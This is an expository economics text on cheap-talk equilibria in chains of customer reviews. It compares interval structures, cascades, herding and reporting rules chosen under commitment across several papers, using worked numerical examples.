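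The algorithm in the appendix stops only if the customer at the boundary would like the receiver to hold a belief of 1. This test fails in the case just described. The customer would not want a belief of 1, so the algorithm continues to look for a further range, although no range above 0.531 has a high enough average. The test should instead use the average of the remaining private beliefs, since a message sent by all customers with those beliefs cannot make a rational receiver more optimistic than that. The error affects the procedure for finding equilibria but not the interval structure.

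Bénabou and Vellodi use the shape of the payoff near its peak to show that the number of ranges is finite. When the receiver's belief is slightly wrong, the first customer's loss is roughly proportional to the square of the error, so it is about the same in either direction. A customer at the boundary between two short ranges is therefore about equally far from the beliefs that the two ranges' messages produce. If one range is very short, the range below it must be very short too, and so on down to the first ranges. But the earlier step rules out very short ranges there.

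Smirnov and Starkov leave open whether the sequence of ranges is finite or infinite. Their argument establishes only the order of the boundaries and beliefs, which is compatible with an infinite series of ever shorter ranges that approaches 1 without reaching it. They don't try to rule this out with an argument about the ranges' widths.

They also assume less about experiences. In both papers, better experiences are stronger evidence that the product is good, and some experiences can be informative enough to overturn almost any belief. Bénabou and Vellodi also assume that the log-likelihood ratio of an experience, which measures how strongly it favours one quality over the other, has a log-concave distribution. Roughly, this means the distribution has a single peak and tails that thin out at least as fast as an exponential curve.

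That assumption matters most near certainty. Lower on the scale, comparing the widths of neighbouring ranges requires little more than a smooth payoff. Near 1, infinitely many small differences between neighbours could add up, and the proof in the appendix doesn't cover this explicitly. Thin tails help because the average of a range then lies towards its lower end, measured in log odds, so each range has to extend further than the last and the ranges soon reach the end of the scale. An endless series is harder to rule out if the distribution is irregular, with very good experiences in clusters. The normal distribution in the example is log-concave, and the calculation there ends after at most five recommendations.

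### More than one equilibrium

In the same market, the first customer and her readers could also settle on a coarser language than the one with five recommendations.

| Recommendations in use | Lowest private belief that leads to one | Receiver's belief after the weakest one | Average combined gain of the second and third customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babbling | all beliefs | 0.50 | 1.049 |
| 1 | 0.316 | 0.55 | 1.119 |
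| 2 | 0.298 | 0.41 | 1.137 |
| 3 | 0.294 | 0.36 | 1.141 |
| 4 | 0.292 | 0.34 | 1.142 |
| 5 | 0.291 | 0.33 | 1.143 |

With only one recommendation available, the second customer's belief is 0.55 whenever she reads it. A customer whose belief is 0.30 wants to keep the market open, but recommending would make the third customer too easy to persuade, so she writes "do not buy". With more recommendations available, the weakest one leaves the receiver closer to the cutoff, so customers in more of the conflict region can use it. The number of recommendations stops at five because, with a sixth, the weakest would leave the receiver's belief below 1/3, where she refuses to buy.

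Almost all of the improvement comes from the first two recommendations. The first lets customers with bad experiences end the market, and the second separates lukewarm approval from strong approval. Finer distinctions add almost nothing because they rarely change the third customer's decision.

The second customer's review is a further source of multiple equilibria, since she has no strong reason to be precise. Smirnov and Starkov point out that every equilibrium in which her review can stop a purchase gives the same payoffs as one with two messages, "buy" and "do not buy". The first customer is therefore equally well off whether the second writes a precise review or only makes clear whether to buy.

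The outcome depends heavily, however, on whether the third customer uses the second customer's review. Suppose she ignores it, and the second customer, knowing this, writes something meaningless. This babbling is an equilibrium even though the two agree completely. The third customer now learns nothing from the second's purchase, so the first has no reason to encourage it at a loss. The first customer wants both of them to buy if her private belief is at least 1/3 and neither to buy otherwise, and she can report that belief exactly.

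Smirnov and Starkov prove more generally that, without commitment, the first customer can reveal everything if and only if each of her messages starts a cascade, meaning that nothing later customers write will change what anyone does. In the example, the average combined gain is 1.098 when she reveals everything. This is higher than the 1.049 when she babbles and the second customer is informative, but lower than in any equilibrium where she makes vague recommendations and the third customer listens to the second.

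Both papers concentrate on equilibria in which the second customer is informative. Bénabou and Vellodi support this with small payoff shocks that make her strictly prefer honesty. The shocks are enough in their main model, where a published experience is hard evidence that the third customer can't disregard. They aren't quite enough with cheap talk, because they give the second customer a reason to be exact only if the third listens, and the third may ignore her. The better reason to expect honesty at this stage is that the two customers have the same interests and gain nothing from misunderstanding each other.

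This choice is also consistent with all six rows of the table, since the second customer is honest in every one. The meaning of the first customer's messages still depends on shared expectations.

### When the wording makes no difference

Noise spreads when a group of customers wants to mislead and the third customer's decision depends on how strongly the first recommended the product. In a limiting case that separates these two conditions, the first customer's experience is as noisy as before, but the second customer's purchase fully reveals the quality, perhaps because she is an engineer who takes the product apart. She then tells the third customer what she found.

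The third customer now buys if and only if the product is good. If the first customer's private belief is b, the second customer's expected gain from buying is 3b − 1 and the third's is 2b, so the first customer's payoff from any recommendation is

V = 5b − 1.

The formula no longer contains the receiver's belief m. A purchase still requires m to be at least 1/3, but above 1/3 its exact value affects nobody, because what the second customer discovers overrides whatever she believed before.

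The payoff is positive for any b above 0.2, so the conflict region now runs from 0.2 to 0.333 and contains 15% of first customers instead of 6%. The second customer will still act on these customers' message only if some customers with better experiences send it too. A single recommendation that covers private beliefs from 0.2 to about 0.43 is enough, because the average belief in that range is 1/3.

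Every customer whose private belief is above 0.43 can report it exactly. In the original market, exact reporting failed because customers just below the boundary would claim a belief at the boundary. Here, all recommendations give those customers the same payoff, so they gain nothing by misreporting. About 63% of first customers can therefore report their beliefs exactly, even though the conflict is larger than in the original market.

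The two markets differ in that a customer in the original one cares which recommendation she sends. She makes a slightly stronger claim, if one is available, rather than let the receiver underestimate her, and this wish for accuracy spreads the noise upwards. The first vague message arises in the conflict region. Customers who want the receiver to be well informed then make the next message vague by switching to it whenever it describes them better.

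Exact reports in the limiting case depend on the first customer's indifference, so they break down if the second customer's experience leaves even a little doubt about the quality. The first customer's payoff then has a single peak at the truth again, and a customer just below the lowest exact report would claim to be at it. The loss from vagueness, however, shrinks gradually as the experience becomes more informative. If the first customer's private belief is 0.5 but the receiver believes 1/3, the first customer's payoff is 0.080 lower than if the receiver also believed 0.5 when the second customer's experience has a standard deviation of 4. The loss is 0.007 when the standard deviation is 1, and it disappears when the purchase reveals everything.

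## Comparison with static cheap talk

The division head in Crawford and Sobel's model and the reviewer in Smirnov and Starkov's market both name a range instead of a number. Their reasons differ, but the difference is hard to see in the market with normally distributed utilities, because the shape of the distribution affects every boundary. An artificial example, not taken from any of the papers, makes the comparison exact.

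### An example with equal ranges

Suppose the first customer's private belief b is uniform on the range from 0 to 1, so that every value is equally likely. The second customer buys if her belief m is at least 0.4. Without a purchase the first customer gets 0, and with one she gets

(b − 0.3) − (m − b)².

This equals (b − 0.4) + [0.1 − (m − b)²]. The first term is the second customer's expected gain. The bracket represents the third customer's gain, which is largest when the second customer's belief is correct. In a real market, the third customer's gain would also vary with b. A sender exactly at the cutoff values a correctly informed purchase at 0.1. If she can make the second customer believe 0.4, she wants a purchase at any private belief above 0.308, so the conflict region runs from 0.308 to 0.4.

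Suppose two ranges whose messages both lead to a purchase meet at a boundary t. If the lower range has width w and the upper one has width v, their messages leave the receiver with beliefs of t − w/2 and t + v/2. The sender at the boundary wants the receiver to believe t, so her losses are w²/4 and v²/4, and she is indifferent only if v = w. All ranges that lead to a purchase therefore have the same width.

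At the lowest boundary, Δ₁, the sender is indifferent between ending the market and making the weakest recommendation, which overstates her belief by w/2. So Δ₁ − 0.3 = w²/4. If N ranges of width w fill the space from Δ₁ to 1, then

w²/4 + Nw = 0.7, and so w = √(4N² + 2.8) − 2N.

| Buying messages | Lowest belief that leads to one | Width of each range | Receiver's belief after each | Sender's average payoff |
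|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babbling | all beliefs | 1 | 0.5 | 0.117 |
| 1 | 0.392 | 0.608 | 0.696 | 0.222 |
| 2 | 0.328 | 0.336 | 0.496, 0.832 | 0.238 |
| 3 | 0.313 | 0.229 | 0.428, 0.657, 0.886 | 0.242 |
| 4 | 0.307 | 0.173 | 0.394 after the weakest | no equilibrium |

With three buying messages, the boundaries are at 0.313, 0.542 and 0.771. A fourth message fails because the weakest recommendation would leave the receiver with a belief of 0.394, and she refuses to buy below 0.4. Five or more messages also fail, because the narrower ranges would bring that belief even closer to 0.3.

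### Equal and growing widths

With a constant bias of 1/20, which also allows at most three messages, the intervals are 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533 wide. The three buying ranges in the review example are all 0.229 wide.

The widths differ because the sender and receiver disagree in different states. A sender with a constant bias is tempted to exaggerate in every state, so each interval must be 4d wider than the last. In the review example, the sender and receiver disagree only when b is between about 0.3 and 0.4. The sender has no wish to exaggerate at 0.542 or 0.771, so the ranges on either side of each point are equally wide.

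As a result, senders with the lowest beliefs are the most precise under a constant bias. In the review example, someone with a private belief of 0.95 is as vague as someone at 0.35, although only the second has anything to hide. The message "do not buy" covers a wider range, from 0 to 0.313, but this does no harm because nobody acts on the details after a refusal. Bénabou and Vellodi note that senders with very low beliefs could just as well reveal them exactly.

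In the market with normal utilities, the widths of the ranges were 0.081, 0.081, 0.090, 0.111 and 0.346. One cause of this growth is that overstating a high belief reduces the sender's payoff slightly less than understating it by the same amount, so the recommendation above a boundary can lie further from it than the recommendation below. The growth doesn't come from a bias that extends up the scale.

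The other cause is the distribution of private beliefs. *Strategic Communication with a Small Conflict of Interest* (Dilmé, 2022) describes its effect in static cheap talk. If high states are rarer than low ones, the average state in an interval lies below the midpoint, and so does the receiver's action. The next interval must then be wider to keep the sender at the boundary indifferent, just as if she had a positive bias. The normal market's top range is so wide because private beliefs close to 1 are rare there.

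### Whether exact reports can return

With a constant bias and a continuous state, exact reports are impossible everywhere because a sender in any state would shade her report upwards. In the review example, exact reports are impossible above the cutoff even though no sender there wants to shade her report. A static model without later customers has the same property, so it is not peculiar to reviews.

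In *Toxic Types and Infectious Communication Breakdown*, Eliaz and Frug (2022) study an employer and a job applicant who knows her own ability. If the employer hires her, both want the task that fits her ability best. The applicant would rather have any task than no job, but the employer would rather not hire applicants of very low ability, whom Eliaz and Frug call "toxic types". Toxic types imitate somewhat better applicants, and the resulting vagueness spreads to all other applicants' messages. When ability is uniformly distributed and the employer always hires, the ranges of ability that share a message have equal widths, for the same reason as in the review example.

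The two settings differ at the bottom of the quality scale. A reviewer who thinks a product is very bad wants the reader to know it, so she is willing to send the message "do not buy". No applicant would send a message that leads to certain rejection if another message might get her a job. The lowest range in the hiring model therefore starts at 0 and has to include enough able applicants to make hiring worthwhile.

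Eliaz and Frug prove that the number of ranges is finite for a broad class of distributions and losses, provided that both parties' losses are symmetric, so that errors of the same size in either direction cause the same loss. The hard part is ruling out an infinite sequence of shrinking ranges. Within a short range, a smooth distribution is almost flat, so the average lies close to the middle and the next range can be only slightly shorter. They use this to limit how fast the ranges can shrink, and show that infinitely many of them would have a total length greater than 1.

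Exact reports are possible again when losses need not be symmetric. In one of their examples, the employer's loss from underestimating an applicant is four times his loss from overestimating her by the same amount, so he picks the task two thirds of the way up any range she reports. If an applicant is at the boundary between a range of width w and the next range up, of width v, the lower range's task is w/3 below her ability and the upper range's task is 2v/3 above it. Her own loss is symmetric, so she is indifferent between the two tasks when v = w/2, which makes each range half as wide as the one below it. With suitable payoffs, the first range runs from 0 to 1/4, the next from 1/4 to 3/8, and so on, and together they reach only 1/2. Every applicant above 1/2 reports her ability exactly.

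When an exact report sits next to a vague range, senders at the top of that range normally prefer to make the exact report. Here, no range sits directly next to the exact report at 1/2, because the ranges shrink to zero width as they approach it. Senders just below 1/2 therefore gain nothing by claiming to be at 1/2.

A reader of reviews can't lean upwards in this way, since Bayes' rule fixes her belief at the average of the senders who use the message. A lopsided distribution of private beliefs can move the average away from the middle, but if the distribution is smooth this effect becomes negligible in very short ranges. (Eliaz and Frug's theorem doesn't quite cover the normal market, because it requires some minimum density everywhere and the density of private beliefs there falls to zero at 1. A falling density makes ranges wider, however, so it doesn't help exact reports to return.)

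Other static models allow much more precise communication than the review example, even though the sender and receiver agree in far fewer cases. Suppose the sender's bias is zero at one state in the middle of the range, positive above it and negative below it, so she wants to exaggerate how far the state is from that point. An equilibrium can then have infinitely many messages, which become ever more precise near the point of agreement. *Pricing for Information Revelation in Demand Response* (2026) applies this result to electricity pricing, with a bias that changes linearly with the state. If the point of agreement lies outside the range of possible states, the bias always has the same sign and the number of messages is finite.

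The reviewer and her reader agree at every private belief above 0.4, yet they can use only three buying messages. The difference from static cheap talk comes from how much they disagree where talk begins. Close to an isolated point of agreement, the bias is tiny, so the ranges around it can be tiny too. Here, the receiver changes her decision at 0.4, where the sender still values a purchase at 0.1. Senders with beliefs below 0.4 will therefore also send the weakest buying message, and there are enough of them that its range cannot be narrow.

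### What happens as the conflict shrinks

To see how the width depends on the conflict, replace the sender's payoff of 0.1 at the cutoff with k. Her payoff from a purchase becomes (b − 0.4 + k) − (m − b)². The lowest boundary is then at 0.4 − k + w²/4, and the weakest recommendation leaves the receiver with a belief w/2 higher. She buys only if that belief is at least 0.4, so

w²/4 + w/2 ≥ k, and so w ≥ √(1 + 4k) − 1.

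For k = 0.1 the minimum width is 0.183, so three ranges of width 0.229 satisfy the condition but four of width 0.173 do not. When k is small, the minimum is about 2k, because senders as far as k below the cutoff want to make the weakest recommendation, and senders up to about k above the cutoff must also make it to bring the average up to 0.4. All the higher ranges then have the same width.

Under a constant bias, the widths depend on the square root of the conflict. Each interval is 4d wider than the one below it, so N intervals fill the space from 0 to 1 when 2dN² is roughly 1, and the average width is about √(2d). Dilmé shows that when the bias is small, the squared width of the interval containing state θ is approximately 8dθ. The top interval is thus about twice as wide as the average one, while those near 0 are very narrow.

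| Value of k or d | Most buying messages, payoff k at the cutoff | Width of each range | Most messages, constant bias d | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 0.229 | 2 | 0.500 |
| 0.05 | 6 | 0.108 | 3 | 0.333 |
| 0.01 | 30 | 0.020 | 7 | 0.143 |
| 0.001 | 300 | 0.002 | 22 | 0.045 |

The bias d is the distance between the actions that two people prefer, while k is the payoff that one of them attaches to a purchase at the cutoff. Their sizes cannot be compared, so the rows do not match equal conflicts. But we can compare how quickly the widths fall down each column. When k falls by a factor of 100, the ranges become more than 100 times narrower, but the same proportional fall in d makes the average interval only 11 times narrower.

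The losses differ in the same way. In the review example, the average squared error in the receiver's belief when she buys is w²/12, or about k²/3 when k is small. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) gives the receiver's loss under a constant bias as 1/(12N²) + (N² − 1)d²/3, or about d/3 in the finest equilibrium. Halving the conflict therefore removes about three quarters of the loss in the review example and about half under a constant bias.

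A rare conflict can add a little noise to every message. In the review example, noise does not fade as private beliefs move away from the conflict region. With k = 0.01, the sender at 0.95 and the sender at 0.41 each name a range 0.020 wide. But the noise shrinks everywhere when the conflict shrinks, and at k = 0 every sender can report exactly. Eliaz and Frug find the same in their hiring model. With quadratic losses and uniform abilities, their most efficient equilibrium has four ranges if 10% of applicants are toxic and 49 if 1% are.

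The second claim holds only in the finest equilibrium, because a tiny conflict makes precise communication possible but doesn't guarantee it. With k = 0.001, there is an equilibrium with 300 buying messages, but there is also one with a single buying message that covers all private beliefs above 0.469.

Width is also a poor measure of the sender's loss. Suppose she cares less about accuracy, so that her loss from a wrong belief is only λ(m − b)². The minimum width becomes (√(1 + 4λk) − 1)/λ. With k = 0.1, it is 0.183 when λ is 1 and 0.200 when λ is 0.01. The messages are about as coarse in both cases, but the loss from an error of a given size is a hundredth as large in the second. The same thing happened in the market where the second customer's purchase revealed nearly everything.

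### A static game whose payoffs come from the future

For the first customer, the dynamic three-customer market can be reduced to a static game. Her payoff V(m | b) averages over everything that might follow, and it depends only on her private belief b and the belief m that she produces. A sender's payoff in static cheap talk has the same form, with b as the state and m as the action. We can complete the game with a hypothetical receiver who only guesses b and whose loss is her squared error. This receiver picks the average private belief of the senders who use the message, as Bayes' rule requires.

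This reduction assumes that the second customer reports honestly and that the product is either good or bad. A belief about two possibilities is a single number, so m contains everything about the first review that matters later. This fails when Eliaz and Frug extend their hiring model to two periods. After the first period, the employer sees a measure of the applicant's ability, which is correct with a probability of at least one half and otherwise random. He can then keep her on the same task, move her to another or fire her. How he should interpret the measure depends on both the middle and the width of the range she named, so a single number no longer summarises her message. Communication also becomes much worse, with at most two ranges however rare the toxic types are.

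Crawford and Sobel assume, as Chen and colleagues set out, that each party's payoff is smooth in the action and has a single peak, and that the sender prefers a higher action than the receiver in every state. Smirnov and Starkov point out that the reduced review game violates the last assumption in particular. In their market, the sender and receiver prefer the same action at most private beliefs, so the interval structure cannot depend on their preferences always conflicting.

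The reduced game also violates the smoothness assumption. In the uniform example, a sender whose private belief is 0.4 gets 0 if the receiver believes 0.399 and 0.1 if she believes 0.4. One could suspect that this jump, rather than the local conflict, spreads the noise.

Dilmé's analysis suggests that the jump isn't necessary. When states are uniformly distributed and the bias is small and varies with the state, he finds that the squared width of the intervals grows at a rate of eight times the local bias. If the bias is 0.01 at states below 0.1 and negligible above (he assumes it is exactly zero only at isolated states), the intervals grow to a width of about 0.09 and stay that wide up to 1. Noise can therefore spread from a region of conflict into a region of near agreement even when payoffs are smooth.

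His formula gives the right width for the review example. In the conflict region, the sender's preferred belief is the cutoff, so her bias is 0.4 − b. The integral of this bias over a region of length k is k²/2, and eight times that is 4k², the square of the width 2k. The example violates several of the formula's assumptions, so the match may be a coincidence.

The arguments for expecting the finest equilibrium apply less well here. Jain and Roy point out that under a constant bias, the sender and the receiver rank the equilibria in the same order before the sender learns the state. In the review example, their rankings differ. If the second customer's gain from buying is b − 0.4, her average gain is 0.180 with one buying message, 0.177 with two and 0.176 with three. More messages allow the first customer to recommend the product at lower private beliefs, and the extra trials reduce the second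 customer's average gain. The same happens in the normal market.

The "no incentive to separate" test of Chen and colleagues doesn't settle the matter either. It rejects an equilibrium if the sender in the lowest state would rather prove what she knows. A reviewer with a private belief of 0 gets a payoff of 0 by writing "do not buy" and would get the same by proving her belief, so all three equilibria with buying messages pass, and only babbling fails. In the hiring model, as Eliaz and Frug observe, the test rules out nothing, because an applicant who proved that she had the lowest ability would lose any chance of a job. The remaining argument for three messages is that they give the second and third customers the highest combined gain, which is 0.242 in the uniform example, against 0.238 with two messages.

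## Chains without a last receiver

The three-customer market reduces to a static game because the second customer reports honestly, since nobody comes after the third. If a fourth customer follows, the second is in the first's former position. Near the buying cutoff, she wants her reader to buy even at a loss, so she shades her review, and the first customer has to anticipate this. With a fifth customer, the third shades her review too. If the chain never ends, there is no honest customer to work backwards from.

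### What a reviewer has to foresee

In Smirnov and Starkov's model, one new customer arrives in every period, forever. A reviewer gives the next customer's gain a weight of 1, the following customer's a weight of β, the one after that β², and so on, where β is below 1. All the customers after the next one have a combined weight of 1 if β is 0.5, and 9 if β is 0.9.

The record of reviews grows without limit, so Smirnov and Starkov assume that it affects behaviour only through the date and the public belief it produces. In a Markov equilibrium, behaviour does not depend on the date either, so a customer who starts from a public belief of 0.5 and forms a private belief of 0.4 writes the same review whether she is the third customer or the three-hundredth.

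Let V_H(m) be the discounted gain of everyone after the next customer if the product is good and the next customer starts with a belief of m. Let V_L(m) be the same quantity for a bad product. If the next customer buys, the reviewer's payoff is

V(m | b) = bH + (1 − b)L − c + β·[b·V_H(m) + (1 − b)·V_L(m)].

V_H is never negative and V_L is never positive, because buyers gain on average from a good product and lose on average from a bad one. With three customers, both values followed directly from the third customer's chances of buying. In a chain, they also depend on how much the next reviewer reveals, which depends on m.

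This dependence can make the payoff jump. Suppose that one more customer arrives before the three in the earlier market, and that reviewers always use the finest language available. A language with five recommendations is only just possible at a starting belief of 0.5, because the weakest recommendation lowers its reader's belief to 1/3, the lowest at which she buys. A small change in the starting belief in one direction would push her belief below 1/3, so the finest language available would have only four recommendations. The average combined gain of the last two customers then jumps down from 1.143 to 1.142.

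The drop is tiny, but if the new customer's private belief is just on the wrong side of the jump, she does better by misleading her reader slightly, because the next review will then be more precise. The proof for three customers relied on a payoff that changes smoothly and peaks at the truth, and neither property is guaranteed here.

Bénabou and Vellodi stop at three customers for a related reason. With a fourth, the second customer's reporting would vary with her belief, so the first would have to consider how a review would affect both the second's purchase and her review. Bénabou and Vellodi expect this difficulty to persist in infinite chains.

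### Truth when later reviews cannot matter

Some results about cascades hold without a full solution. In a cascade, later messages no longer affect what anyone does. "Do not buy" always starts one, since nobody buys again. A recommendation starts one if every later customer will buy regardless of the reviews in between.

Smirnov and Starkov's Proposition 1 shows that a reviewer can exactly report every private belief above the cutoff only if each message available to her starts a cascade.

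Cascades allow honesty for the same reason as in the three-customer market where the third customer ignored the second's review. In the usual example, a recommendation that starts a cascade gives the reviewer a payoff of (3b − 1)/(1 − β), which is positive exactly when the next customer would want to buy if she knew the truth. With β = 0.9, a recommendation from the customer whose private belief was 0.321 would cause a total loss of about 0.38, ten times the loss to a single buyer, and nobody would learn anything useful. A customer whose belief is above 1/3 is equally happy with every recommendation, so she can report her exact belief.

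Now suppose that a later review could still stop sales after some recommendation. A reviewer whose private belief is exactly at the cutoff expects the next customer to break even, and would expect the same of later customers if they all bought regardless of later reviews. But bad experiences, and so the reviews that stop sales, are more likely with a bad product. Her expected payoff is therefore positive, as is that of reviewers slightly below the cutoff. They would imitate those just above it, so exact reports would no longer be credible.

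The proposition in the 2020 draft also stated the converse, that cascades after every message imply exact reporting. That is too strong, because if readers expect only "buy" or "do not buy" and ignore everything written afterwards, both messages start cascades but neither is exact.

With this kind of honesty, customers miss most of what they could learn. When β = 0.9, σ = 4 and the starting belief is 0.5, an exact first review followed by a cascade gives later customers an average total gain of 5.49. The gain would be 5.00 if the first review were meaningless too, and 10 if it revealed the quality completely.

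### The pooled range around the cutoff

Theorem 2 covers the remaining cases. If at least one of the reviewer's messages does not start a cascade, all reviewers with private beliefs in some range containing the cutoff send the same message.

The proof needs much less than the one for three customers. Reviewers slightly below the cutoff want a purchase, so they send some recommendation. The next customer follows it only if the average private belief behind it is at least p̄, so some reviewers at or above the cutoff must send it too. By the formula for V, the reviewer's payoff from any given message is linear in her private belief b. If a message is best at two private beliefs, it is also best at every belief between them, because if another message's payoff line were higher somewhere in between, it would also be higher at one of the two ends. All the reviewers in between therefore send this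 message or one with the same consequences.

The argument also shows that reviewers with higher private beliefs choose stronger recommendations. If a recommendation has its own distinct consequences, the private beliefs of the reviewers who choose it always form an interval. That interval can be a single point, in which case the report is exact. The reviewer's wish for a purchase and the reader's scepticism together force an interval to have some width only near the cutoff. Theorem 2 therefore doesn't establish how precisely a reviewer with a private belief of 0.9 can report.

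### How bad a product a reviewer might recommend

The pooled range cannot extend all the way down to 0, even if reviewers are very patient. The best possible future after a recommendation is one in which the next customer's purchase settles the quality. If the product is good, everyone buys from then on, which is worth (H − c)/(1 − β). If it is bad, only the next customer loses, and she loses c − L. A reviewer's payoff from recommending therefore satisfies

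V(m | b) ≤ b(H − c)/(1 − β) − (1 − b)(c − L).

The right-hand side is zero at

b = (1 − β)(c − L) / (H − βc − (1 − β)L).

Below this belief, a reviewer who can stop sales will do so. In the example, the bound equals (1 − β)/(3 − β), which is 0.2 for β = 0.5 and 0.048 for β = 0.9. It approaches 1/3, the buying cutoff, as β falls to 0, because a reviewer who cares only about the next customer agrees with her completely. The value 0.2 also appeared in the three-customer market where the second customer's purchase revealed everything. The two match because, at β = 0.5, all the customers after the next one together count as much as one customer.

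The bound holds at every public belief and in every equilibrium where the reviewer can stop sales. Under babbling she cannot, so her private belief makes no difference. The bound is usually far from tight, because one purchase rarely reveals the quality conclusively. When experiences had a standard deviation of 4, the lowest belief that led to a recommendation in the three-customer market was 0.291.

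### The unproved part

The abstract of the 2020 draft went further than these theorems, stating that cheap talk in the model "must necessarily have the interval structure", so that noise persists where the conflict has vanished. But the draft derives that structure only for three customers. Its section on the infinite chain offers only a partial characterization, on the grounds that backward induction is unavailable and even Markov equilibria are too hard to describe fully. The abstract of the 2025 version still says that communication is inevitably noisy, but no longer claims an interval structure. Bénabou and Vellodi point out that Smirnov and Starkov could extend their result on commitment to the infinite horizon, but not their result on cheap talk.

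The gap is more than technical. In the following example, which is not from either paper, messages are vague near the cutoff and exact higher up.

Let β be 0.5, and suppose that readers ignore every review from the third customer onwards. The third customer and everyone after her then act on the same information and together count as one customer, so the first reviewer's payoffs are the same as in the three-customer market. Now suppose that readers also ignore the second customer's review if the first one was very favourable. The following is an equilibrium:

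| First reviewer's private belief | Her message | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.301 | "Do not buy" | Sales end |
| 0.301 to 0.549 | A weak recommendation, which leaves the reader with a belief of 0.432 | The second customer buys, and her review decides whether the others buy |
| Above 0.549 | Her exact belief | Everyone buys |

A reviewer with a private belief of 0.549 gets 1.296 whether she starts a cascade or lets her successors begin with a belief of 0.432. A reviewer with a higher belief prefers the cascade, since successors who begin at 0.432 might give up after one bad experience. She has no reason to misstate her belief, because all exact reports have the same consequences. About 40% of first reviewers are in this group, but the conflict near the cutoff remains.

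It is odd that readers would ignore a useful review from someone who shares their interests. With three customers, Smirnov and Starkov exclude such cases by assuming that the second review is informative after every recommendation. No equally simple assumption is available for an infinite chain, since Proposition 1 implies that later reviewers can't all be both exact and influential. A proof of the full interval structure would have to specify how much later reviews reveal after each public belief, which is part of what the theory is meant to determine. The example also depends on the date, because reviews lose their influence after the second customer. But Theorem 2 does not exclude a similar pattern in Markov equilibria.

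### Cascades and herding

Economists took the word "cascade" from the theory of herding, where people see their predecessors' actions but not the private signals behind them. Learning breaks down there for a different reason. Suppose a good product brings a gain of 1 and a bad one a loss of 1, both are equally likely, and each person's signal is right 70% of the time. Undecided people follow their own signal. If the first two people buy, the third infers that both had good signals, so before using her own signal she puts the probability that the product is good at 0.845. A bad signal lowers it only to 0.7, so she buys whatever her signal is. Others therefore learn nothing from her purchase, and the fourth person is in the same position. If the product is bad, there is a 9% chance that the first two people both buy and start such a herd.

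In a review chain, a run of purchases keeps producing evidence, because every buyer has a new experience she can describe. Learning stops during such a run only if reviewers write nothing useful or readers ignore the reviews, and it could resume if they changed their habits.

In the review chain, learning ends for good once sales stop, because nobody has new experiences, even though a single experience could overturn any belief. In the herding model, people who don't buy still receive signals, so if signals can be strong enough, somebody will eventually buy against the crowd. With five recommendations in the three-customer market, the first review ends sales of a good product with a probability of about 5.9%, and of a bad one with a probability of about 20.8%.

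Concern for later people does not eliminate herding either. In *Informational Herding, Optimal Experimentation, and Contrarianism*, Smith, Sørensen and Tian (2021) characterized the behaviour that maximizes the discounted sum of everyone's utilities when people still see only actions. The sets of public beliefs at which learning stops shrink but do not vanish, so some herding is efficient. An early version, *Informational Herding and Optimal Experimentation* (Smith and Sørensen, 1997), had found that herds on the wrong action still occur when people care about their successors.

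Altruists in that model communicate through their actions. In the numerical example, the third person might refuse to buy after a bad signal, giving up an expected gain of 0.4 so that her successors learn about the signal. In a later draft with the same title, Smith and Sørensen (2005) found that people should lean more strongly against an action as it becomes more popular, if the signals satisfy a log-concavity condition like the one in Bénabou and Vellodi's proof.

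Brandl, Huang and Jain (2026), in *On the Inefficiency of Social Learning*, consider a planner in such a setting who controls what people learn about the past and can also pay them to choose particular actions. They prove that if learning is inefficient without her, no combination of information control and payments makes it efficient on a finite budget.

An altruist who signals through her own action willingly accepts a lower payoff to inform others. In the review chain, the reader gets the lower payoff instead, which gives the reviewer a reason to mislead that the altruist in the herding model does not have.

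## If the sender could commit to a rule in advance

So far, every reviewer has chosen her words after using the product. Suppose instead that she chooses a reporting rule before she knows how her purchase will turn out, that later customers know the rule, and that she always follows it. Economists call this commitment. Smirnov and Starkov also interpret the rule as a social norm for writing reviews, the one a benevolent planner would choose.

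Under the best rule, reviewers are less than fully honest near the buying cutoff, so that sales continue when a reviewer's private belief falls in the conflict region. Always telling the truth would stop vagueness from spreading, but it would also end those sales.

### The best rule

Smirnov and Starkov's Theorem 1 describes this rule for the infinite chain. For every public belief at which a customer buys, there is a private belief l below the cutoff p̄ and another, r, above it, such that:

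- below l, she reports her private belief exactly, and sales end;
- from l to r, she sends one vague message, which leaves the next customer with a belief of exactly p̄, so that he is indifferent and buys;
- above r, she reports her private belief exactly, and the next customer buys.

The theorem settles the infinite chain, which the results on cheap talk do not. Under cheap talk, a reviewer might prefer to mislead even a customer who was certain to buy, because a slightly different belief could make his own review more informative. With commitment, the next customer chooses the rule that, given his belief, does most for the people after him. If he shares the reviewer's belief, he chooses the rule she would have chosen for him, so she can't do better than to tell a buyer the truth.

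Let V*(b) be the reviewer's payoff when her private belief is b and the next customer knows it and buys. For any fixed message, her payoff is a straight line in b. Telling the truth gives her the highest of these lines at each b, so V* is convex, meaning that it never bends downwards. Using one message for several beliefs above the cutoff therefore never raises her average payoff. A vague message can raise it only if a customer who would otherwise refuse decides to buy.

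The proof that such an equilibrium exists starts with any guess about how much each public belief is worth to later customers. The best l and r for that guess imply a new set of values. Each repetition of this calculation multiplies the distance between any two guesses by at most the discount factor β, so all guesses converge on the same values. The equilibrium payoffs are unique among equilibria in which behaviour depends only on the public belief and everyone can see the rules in use.

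### Why a little vagueness pays

Under a rule that departs slightly from complete honesty, customers with private beliefs up to ε below the cutoff recommend the product. Just enough customers above the cutoff send the same message to keep the average belief of those who send it at p̄.

The number of customers added below the cutoff is proportional to ε. Each causes a trial that would not have happened under honesty, and near the cutoff such a trial is worth about V*(p̄), which is positive. The gain is therefore of order ε. The customers above the cutoff lose some accuracy, but the next customer underestimates their beliefs only slightly, and the payoff is almost flat near its peak at the truth. Smirnov and Starkov show that the total loss is at most of order ε², so the gain is larger when ε is small enough.

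The earlier example with uniform private beliefs shows the sizes involved. The cutoff there is 0.4, and a purchase gives the first customer (b − 0.3) − (m − b)². If everyone between 0.4 − ε and 0.4 + ε sends the same message, her average payoff changes by

0.1ε − ε²/2 − 2ε³/3.

The term 0.1ε is what the extra trials would be worth if all the added customers were exactly at the cutoff. They are slightly below it, which reduces the gain by ε²/2, and the vagueness itself reduces it by another 2ε³/3. With ε = 0.01, these three amounts are 0.001, 0.00005 and less than 0.000001, so the loss from introducing a little vagueness is tiny compared with the gain from the extra trials.

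The total is largest when 0.1 − ε − 2ε² = 0, which gives ε = 0.085. The best rule therefore pools private beliefs from 0.315 to 0.485.

### Where the band begins and ends

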